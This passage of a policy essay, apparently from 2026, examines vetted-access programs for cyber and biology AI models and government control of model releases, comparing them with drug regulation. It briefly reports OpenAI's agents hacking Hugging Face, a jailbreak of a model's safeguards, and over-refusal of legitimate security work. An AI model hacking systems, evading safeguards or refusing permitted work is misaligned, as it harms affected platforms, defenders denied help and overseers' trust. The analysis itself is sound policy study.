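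Loosening the classifiers does little if the model still refuses. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login check. The public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of them. The same model completed 2 percent with the classifiers removed, which is the access OpenAI gave approved users in the lower of two tiers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and reserved for the upper tier, completed 95 percent. OpenAI therefore gives a different model to users it approves for the riskiest work.

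One of OpenAI's published examples was a request for a tool to get past a Mac's protections and read a browser's stored data, with no mention of whose Mac it was. Of the four versions OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. At that level of access, safety depends mostly on admitting the right people and monitoring what they do.

Developers can also make a model stricter for particular users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, a later model, so that the company can make it refuse more kinds of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

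### Project Glasswing

Anthropic initially chose who could use its strongest cyber model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave the model, which it considered too dangerous to release widely, to roughly 50 organizations under a program called Project Glasswing. They included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The partners were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model.

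By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Repairs did not keep up with discoveries. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck was now verifying flaws, reporting them and writing patches. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". In the blog post *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, claudenews (2026) gives a later count of 129,000 verified findings from Glasswing partners and rightly objects that verifying a flaw does not fix it.

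Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools, far too many to pick by hand. In August it made Mythos 5 available through Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer cannot give Mythos instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model, and that fixed outputs such as patches are much safer. In October Anthropic opened direct access to many more users through its Cyber Verification Program.

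### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The program used to have one level of access, which did not include Mythos. Since October 6, 2026, it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The table follows the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team attacks an organization's systems, with the organization's permission, to find weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
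|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, developing attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None |

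Individuals who apply for Defense Access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and how they will use Claude.

Red Team applicants must also show that they do this work professionally. A company with its own red team needs evidence of a security program, such as a recognized certificate or a program, at least a year old, that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The company must also name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report.

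A testing firm can qualify with one credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential can apply if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work for a client.

For Specialized Access, applicants must prove they are authorized to test critical systems and must explain what they can't do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews each new applicant with the US government, but moved existing Glasswing members into this tier without making them apply again.

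Anthropic also tries to stop outsiders from using approved accounts. Organizations with Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, they must use a login method that resists phishing and will no longer be able to use long-lived keys. The upper tiers also require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

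Applicants attest to these controls themselves, though Anthropic's software can enforce some of them. On Claude Console, its service for developers, an organization that exceeds its user limit loses the special access everywhere until it is back within the limit. A false statement about background checks would be much harder to catch.

Participants must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can check for misuse, and by default people review what its automated systems flag. Organizations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can avoid retention for internal work. Retention is a real concession for security teams because their requests may describe unpatched vulnerabilities.

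Approval covers work on an organization's own systems. Firms that want to use Claude for customers need separate approval for each service or product, and serving customers without it is grounds for removal. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's staff operate the model and review everything the customer receives. It also accepts applications for defensive products in which customers cannot direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it.

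Some uses stay off limits in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference and attacks that cause physical damage. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't loosen the safeguards on biology.

Anthropic may turn down an organization that it cannot verify or whose main business isn't defensive cybersecurity. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also mentions the risk that an organization might divert the capabilities or be forced to share them. Anthropic is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

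A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days. Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand, but an applicant who qualifies for a lower tier gets that access while waiting.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its program in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and aimed to admit more users than Anthropic did at first. By May it offered three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes:

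- **GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards** was for general use.
- **GPT-5.5 with trusted access** had looser classifiers, so that verified defenders could analyze malicious software or check whether a repair worked.
- **GPT-5.5-Cyber** was for specialists doing authorized break-in tests. OpenAI had trained it mainly to be more permissive, not more capable, and required stronger verification and account controls.

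OpenAI illustrated the differences with a publicly known software flaw. When a user asked for a working demonstration of the flaw, the standard version refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether a system was running an affected version. With trusted access, the same model wrote and tested the demonstration. When asked to try the attack on a live website, it refused and suggested ways to check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack software and tried it on a test server.

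OpenAI said approved users still could not get help with stealing passwords, deploying malicious software or attacking other people's systems. The example with the live website shows how hard it is to tell an attack from an authorized test, because a website's address does not reveal whether its owner has agreed to one.

In August OpenAI named its two tiers of vetted access Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for advanced testing. Users need the higher tier to access the newest models, according to an OpenAI help page.

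| Model | Standard account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
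| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for its cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers on November 5 and planned to extend it to all Red customers within weeks, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

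After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app it stays off until the user switches it on. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. Since September, OpenAI has required them to use hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a login. Approved customers may not resell access or build it into products for others.

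OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about the evidence it wants from applicants. It considers an applicant's identity, intended use and risk, and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion gives reviewers a lot of latitude and probably helps well-known applicants.

Vetting users also can't ensure that the model itself behaves safely. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, it was still investigating how its own AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new model was not involved, but OpenAI acknowledged that reduced safeguards carry risks from misaligned models as well as from malicious users. It urged customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the model takes them. Drug restrictions have no equivalent problem,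 because a drug has no effect until someone takes it.

Google's Fairwind Program is a smaller version of the same arrangement. It serves a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Shao reports that vetted defenders in the program can use Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's most advanced models, without its cyber guardrails.

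### Access for biologists

OpenAI relies heavily on vetting users of GPT-Rosalind, its model for life science research. It trained version 5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and describes trusted access as the primary safeguard.

Only institutions can apply. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, they must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, such as improving public health. They also need a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person responsible for safety. Only staff with an approved need may use the model. The person who submits the application goes through a government ID check.

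In a related program, OpenAI sponsors access for developers building defenses against disease outbreaks and biological weapons. One of the first participants named in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* is Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops software to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Qualified applicants worldwide can apply, including universities, nonprofits and companies. OpenAI has separately offered GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners with public health or biodefense missions.

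Organizations that don't need GPT-Rosalind can ask OpenAI for fewer restrictions on its ordinary models, according to *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The program is limited to select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, so it excludes biologists working alone.

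OpenAI's application and biodefense pages do not list what GPT-Rosalind still blocks, so outsiders can't tell where its limits are. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program and a cyber one, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model of that name as available to vetted organizations through both programs.

### Results the developers publish

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports on its program pages how many people have applied, how many it has approved, rejected or removed, or how often approved users have misused a model. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the vetting keeps out many attackers or many honest researchers. By contrast, the FDA makes manufacturers assess their REMS.

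There is some evidence of wrongful refusals. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block permitted work. OpenAI's August test gives a rough measure of the problem. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted specialists, completed only 57.3 percent of the advanced requests. If all of those requests were appropriate for such users, it wrongly refused more than two in five. OpenAI said security researchers had complained of persistent refusals, and the next model largely solved the problem. However, OpenAI chose the test requests, and the test did not cover legitimate users who never got approval.

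The figure for Fable 5 is even less informative. The safeguard activates in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but those sessions could belong mostly to attackers or mostly to students doing homework.

The companies are more willing to publish the flaws their models find. According to Shao, researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to discover 81 serious flaws in the Firefox web browser. They also developed working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These numbers are good evidence that defenders benefit from access. They also show how much damage a dishonest user could do, but they don't measure how likely the vetting is to stop such a user.

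### Who gets in, and who profits

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets the two companies help decide which defenders get the best tools while making money from those tools. Shao describes GPT-6 Cyber as part of OpenAI's push for business customers and cites a forecast that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion.

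OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos "fear-based marketing" a month before OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted users, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026). OpenAI had been vetting users since February, so the companies seem to have disagreed more about how many people to admit than about whether to vet them.

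Large organizations have an advantage. They were prominent among the first Glasswing partners, and both companies' upper cyber tiers are closed to individual applicants. A company with a security department can produce certificates and audit reports that a talented independent researcher may not have. When Anthropic offered $15 million in support to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, the credits covered its public models but not Mythos, according to StateScoop.

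The developers have reasonable answers to some of this. Anthropic gave Mythos first to organizations whose software many others depend on, so people without access could still benefit from the repairs. It has since opened Defense Access to individuals on ordinary paid plans, promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software and started offering free scans to open-source projects. OpenAI says that buying its services does not guarantee approval. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a limited time to strengthen their systems before advanced attack tools become widely available. That is a good reason to admit defenders quickly, but companies still need a way to decide which of them to admit first.

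Anthropic also competes with some of its applicants. Its own product, Claude Security, has run on Mythos 5 since August. In early October Anthropic was working with chosen partners on similar products but was not yet reviewing applications from other firms. Anthropic argues that direct access is riskier, which justifies caution about products that let customers prompt the model. That is a weaker reason to delay a rival's scanner that would return only the same kind of fixed results as Claude Security. By December Anthropic was accepting applications for such products if they were for defense and the firm agreed to data retention.

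## Government decisions about who may use AI models

AI companies in the United States mostly chose their own users until June 2026. That month the federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models, and then approved the first customers for a new OpenAI model.

### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

Officials became interested in reviewing models before release after Anthropic revealed in April how good Claude Mythos Preview was at hacking. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order under which companies would release such models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). The tech industry and others in the White House objected, according to CSIS's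 *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21, but the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, Lawfare reported. A commentary in Just Security attributes the delay to concern that the order could slow American firms competing with China.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer a covered model for government testing for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

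David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, answered fears of an "FDA for AI" by saying that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The actual clause is weaker, providing only that nothing in that section of the order authorizes mandatory licensing. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

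### The export-control letter of June 12

In a letter that Anthropic received on the evening of Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for records of these decisions, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

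In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, immediately and without public comment. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein calls the authority plausible but sees a gap in it, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, and a model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use it over the internet. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access.

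Officials and Anthropic disagree about the danger. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help someone build a working cyber weapon. He said the administration used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a handful of minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. The government has published no evaluation of its own, so outsiders can't check Sacks's account.

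On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline. This fits the logic of vetted access, even though it seems backward, because only known defenders could use Mythos. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models were available again on July 1.

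### Approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 unnamed customers. O'Brien reports that these customers needed the administration's approval. OpenAI described a smaller role for the government, saying it had limited the release at the government's request and told the government who was taking part.

OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, but acknowledged that combining it with other tools could create unforeseen risks. It also said government control of access should not become "the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

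Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. He makes a similar case in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*. The timing supports him, although OpenAI has not said that anyone threatened it. A company that expects an export-control letter if it refuses a request is in much the same position as one that needs a license. It is harder to tell whether the system still works this way, because the administration has kept its later rules secret.

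### The framework and the trusted partner list

The White House completed its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Schwartz and Palazzolo report in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* that it invited companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to review the framework. The Next Web reported that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. When reporters asked about the contents, an official replied that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

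Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. The government soon produced 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to AI critic Gary Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. But on October 30, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to The Information's November report, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

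The refusal came with an index of the records, which is the best public evidence about the list. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes what it contains:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government withheld it partly under an exemption for classified information, although the official had implied in August that it was unclassified.
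- Another 28 records, mostly emails, told AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a model before its release.
- The last is a draft executive order from May 24, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority.

The government said it withheld the emails because it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists that companies gave to the cyber director's office. An organization therefore probably has the best chance of joining the list of partners if it is already a customer of a leading AI company. The emails date from June 25 to September 17, so the government was still clearing partners long after it had lifted the controls on Anthropic.

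The index doesn't show which official makes the final decision on a partner, or why the government accepts some customers and not others. The executive order gives only the purposes of early access, which are to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. Conner imagines an administration giving early access to one political party's national committee before an election and denying it to the other's. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the names and criteria are secret, so the public might never find out if it did.

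Hassett's comparison with drugs fits model testing better than it fits this list. The FDA approves drugs and sets conditions for their use, but it doesn't pick the patients. DEA registration is a closer parallel, but its applicants know which license they need and on what grounds the agency can refuse them.

### What drug law has that this arrangement lacks

Drug law sets a statutory test for restricting access. For a REMS, the test is whether the drug's benefits would outweigh its risks without one. No statute sets such a test for AI models. The NSA's benchmark measures how well a model can hack, so it covers risks but not benefits. A legal analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create mandatory licensing without a statute authorizing it, and that the order invokes none.

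The FDA must also publish its reasons for a safety restriction. By contrast, the public learned of the alleged Fable jailbreak from the press, as the Cato Institute points out. There are good reasons for some secrecy, since attackers could learn from a published hacking benchmark what the government fears most, and a description of a jailbreak could help people repeat it. But Protect Democracy says it isn't asking for the benchmark or the threshold. In a letter led partly by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), at least 25 organizations from left and right accept that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework, but they want to see its standards, requirements and structure.

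Drug scheduling divides the decision between scientists at HHS and law enforcement officials at the DEA. Under the AI order, the NSA director both helps set the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. He must consult other officials, including the president's science adviser, but none of them can veto his decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. The centers don't depend on AI companies for money, but they work under Defense Department contracts, so they would be better placed to find technical mistakes than to resist political pressure from the government.

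The AI order compares fairly well with drug regulation on deadlines. Its 30-day limit is shorter than the 179 days the FDA took to approve changes to the lenalidomide program, and the government lifted its hold on GPT-5.6 within two weeks. However, the limit covers only the period before trusted partners get a model, and the order doesn't restrict how long everyone else may have to wait after that. Anthropic's customers also got no warning in June, whereas the DEA must give 30 days' notice even when it schedules a drug in an emergency.

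A drug maker that disputes the contents of a REMS can go to the Drug Safety Oversight Board, and courts can review the FDA's decisions, as they have with mifepristone. The AI order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, though a company might still sue under another law. Anthropic got its models back through 18 days of private negotiation. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators asked what notice companies would get and how they could submit evidence or appeal. Customers left off the list are worse off than the developers, because they can't rebut reasons they have never seen. Even a formal right to sue might be of little use if lawsuits moved as slowly as the Hawaii mifepristone case, since a model can be obsolete within months.

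The FDA must weigh the burden of its restrictions and pay particular attention to patients in rural areas. The AI order similarly directs officials to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate", but it doesn't require anyone to weigh the harm that withholding a model could do. The June shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations. Rozenshtein notes that barring foreign employees could also keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

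The burden also affects which models people choose. The senators report that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate a July hack by OpenAI's agents, because American models refused too much of the work. Those refusals came from the developers' own safeguards, but the senators fear that sudden government restrictions will also push customers toward Chinese models.

### Objections to vetting and to its secrecy

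Most of the critics accept that the government should vet some models or users. The five senators wrote that the government "cannot be passive" as hacking abilities improve, and they want Congress to write the rules. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, calls for rigorous testing of frontier models. In May, before the order, a letter from the Office of Representative Latta (2026) asked the cyber director to expand controlled access for trusted defenders. Conner would let a president temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

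Two days before Anthropic received the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for qualified third parties to test models and for the government to be able to block the release of those with unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favoritism. Anthropic's objection to the June order is therefore consistent with supporting a licensing law. OpenAI, which also vets users itself, objected only to making government approval of customers routine.

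Cato objects to vetting in principle. It thinks FDA-style approval is a poor way to govern a fast-moving technology and expects any such agency to favor some companies and punish others. Yet it thinks the present arrangement may be worse than a formal licensing system, because the FDA at least has to tie its decisions to specific risks and answer to Congress. Cato, too, wants Congress to set limits by statute.

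Cato's fear of retaliation has some basis. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical concerns about military uses of AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. But the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so it wasn't restricting only a company it disliked. Still, it sent Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request. Sacks says this was because Anthropic had already refused a request, but no public record confirms this.

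Cato also worries about speech, because people use AI models to write and argue. A government that can delay a model in secret could demand changes to what it says about politics, and the developer might agree to get the model released. Ben Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) argues that any licensing system for model weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether the weights count as speech. Drug regulators rarely face this problem, since withholding a drug doesn't usually restrict what anyone can say.

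## Turning the drug rules into rules for AI access

Drug regulators control dangerous drugs at several points, from the doctor's training to the manufacturer's reports on results. AI developers have counterparts to most of these controls, particularly those on who gets access. They do much less to check whether an approved user's task is legitimate, and they publish almost nothing about results.

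### Six drug controls and their counterparts

| Drug control | AI counterpart | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of prescribers | Vetting of the organization that applies | Yes |
| Certification of pharmacies | Approval of the cloud platform that serves the model | Partly, since the developer is often its own pharmacy |
| Enrollment of patients | A named account for each user | Yes |
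| Test result before dispensing | Proof that someone has authorized the task | Hardly at all |
| Monitoring of patients | Logs that the developer keeps and reviews | Yes, with exemptions |
| Scheduled assessments | Published reports on outcomes | No |

Vetting an organization resembles certifying a doctor, and neither ensures that the rules will be followed. Most doctors surveyed in the fentanyl program knew that the drugs were unsafe for patients without opioid tolerance, yet many such patients got them. A security firm that knows the rules and passes the review can also break them.

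A pharmacy that dispenses lenalidomide is separate from the manufacturer and must refuse the sale if a required step is missing. An AI developer that runs its own model fills both roles. It can see both the approval and the request, which is a practical advantage, but nobody outside the company has a duty to refuse.

The biggest gap among the daily checks is proof of authorization. Before each sale of lenalidomide, the pharmacist can confirm that the patient has a recent negative pregnancy test. For a break-in test, the equivalent would be proof that the target system's owner has agreed to it. Anthropic's Red Team applicants promise that someone with authority will approve each test, but this promise doesn't prove that any particular test was approved.

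A developer could instead ask the owner to post a one-time code on the target website, much as owners already prove they control a site when they apply for a security certificate. The developer's software would check for the code before letting the model attack. This would work for many websites and networks, but not for a question about a virus's proteins, because there is no owner to give permission.

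### What to restrict

Several researchers have published designs for vetted access, mostly with biology in mind. They disagree about whether to restrict topics, abilities or whole tools.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes restricting access by topic. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker might both ask which features of a virus human antibodies recognize, and the wording doesn't reveal who is asking. Wybitul would sort a model's answers into categories by field and risk, and set access requirements for each. In pathogen biology, basic knowledge would stay open to everyone, gene-editing protocols would require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. Attackers would also find it harder to get an answer by splitting a forbidden question into innocent-looking ones, since those could require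 a certificate too.

Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of all queries. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. But the percentage is an average over all chatbot users, and the burden would fall almost entirely on biologists, who may spend most of their working day on such questions.

The proposal is easier to defend if developers ask for verification only when the model would otherwise refuse, because legitimate users then gain an option without losing any they already had. The weakness, as with the strictest REMS, is that the original refusal may have been a mistake.

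Shah and colleagues describe two ways to build such a system. A developer could make one model without the dangerous ability and another with it, and let approved users reach the second through a separate, secured connection. Or it could offer everyone the same model and check for permission only when a request involves the dangerous ability. Separate models are harder to trick, because a prompt can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. But to make the weaker one, the developer has to either sort its training data into harmless and harmful, which is expensive and error-prone, or remove the knowledge after training, which may only hide it. Wybitul adds that a company with many restricted topics might have to maintain dozens of versions.

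*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), starts by assigning the tool a level. It covers specialized software, such as models that design proteins. A tool that predicts whether two proteins interact might be at level 1. One trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens, and validated with new laboratory data on how variants behave, would be at level 4.

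| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the host's servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

Above level 1, the checks for using a hosted tool are one step looser than those for downloading it. This is sensible because the host can watch for odd requests and cut off a user, so it needs to know less about the user beforehand. Hosted access can also help scientists who lack the computers or programming skill to run a downloaded model.

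### Who vouches for the user

Shah and colleagues borrow from banking law, which requires a bank to form a reasonable belief about who each customer is. An AI developer could similarly check government identification and lists of known terrorists, review the applicant's past queries, and ask for a statement of intended use. Afterward it would watch for sudden jumps in activity or a change of account owner.

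Carter and Butchello scale the checks to the risk. At level 2, an institutional email address may be enough. Level 3 adds proof of identity and some sign that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. At level 4, the host looks at grant documents or calls a colleague who knows the project. The people they interviewed worried that requiring such evidence favors established institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. Small laboratories would also struggle to run the checks, so Carter and Butchello recommend shared platforms hosting many tools. These would be expensive, and some foreign scientists might not trust one run by the US government.

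*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) places the main responsibility on the applicant's university, company or hospital. The institution confirms the researcher's identity and purpose, and it can sponsor outsiders such as independent researchers. The model's host then screens what the model produces and looks for patterns over time. Suppose a user generates sequences that resemble parts of the influenza virus. A reviewer would let the work continue if the stated project is a flu vaccine, but would investigate if it is about mitochondria, which have nothing to do with flu.

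An institution that keeps vouching for people who misuse a model could lose access for all its staff. Opioid distributors did not have this incentive to be careful. Feldman and colleagues would also let hosts share lists of users they have expelled. They leave review times and appeals to each host, which is a serious omission because one host's mistake could shut a scientist out of all the others.

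In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) want an independent evaluation body to certify which tier a system belongs in and a standards organization to publish the criteria, instead of letting developers set the tiers. That would reduce the conflict of interest, though the evaluation body would need access to models and enough staff to keep up with new ones.

None of these designs is backed by a trial. Carter and Butchello drew on six case studies, interviews with 15 experts and a workshop. These are good evidence of what scientists would tolerate, but not of whether the checks stop anyone. The other proposals rest on argument and on comparisons with fields such as banking.

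### What mistakes cost

Developers don't publish the error rates of their vetting, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 10 of them are malicious. The developer admits 10 percent of the malicious applicants and refuses 5 percent of the others. It therefore admits about one malicious user and refuses about 500 legitimate ones, who make up more than 98 percent of the people it refuses.

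| Case | Malicious users admitted | Legitimate users refused | Legitimate users refused per malicious user stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1 | 500 | 56 |
| Gate admits half of the malicious users | 5 | 500 | 100 |
| Gate refuses only 1 percent of legitimate users | 1 | 100 | 11 |
| Gate admits 1 percent of malicious users but refuses 20 percent of the rest | 0.1 | 2,000 | 202 |
| Only 1 applicant is malicious | 0.1 | 500 | 556 |
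| 100 applicants are malicious | 10 | 495 | 6 |

Whether the gate is worth its cost depends on how much additional harm each malicious user would have done with the model. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a legitimate user $5,000 in lost work and each review costs $200. With the starting figures, refusals cost $2.5 million and reviews cost $2 million, for a total of $4.5 million. The gate stops nine malicious users, so it is worth its cost if each would have caused more than $500,000 of additional harm. A ransomware attack on a hospital can easily cause that much, but a better-written phishing email usually can't.

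If only one applicant is malicious, the break-even point rises to $5 million. Such a gate could still make sense for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but it would be hard to defend for routine security work. Compared with the starting figures, the strict gate in the fourth row stops 0.9 more malicious users on average but refuses about 1,500 more legitimate ones.

The calculation leaves out malicious people who never apply because they expect to fail, which makes the gate look worse than it is. It also leaves out approved users who later share an account or have it stolen, which makes the gate look better.

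### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Many proposals for an "FDA for AI" are about approving the model itself. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a regulator requiring a firm to test its product and using the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They argue that this works for drugs because of conditions that advanced AI mostly lacks.

The FDA can identify what it is regulating because a molecule stays the same after approval. But anyone with the right access can change an AI model by training it further or connecting it to new tools, so it is hard to say when it has become a new product. Drug regulators also know many of the injuries to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur, while AI testers have to consider harms that have never happened. Carpenter and Ezell compare this problem with the stress tests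 banks underwent before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

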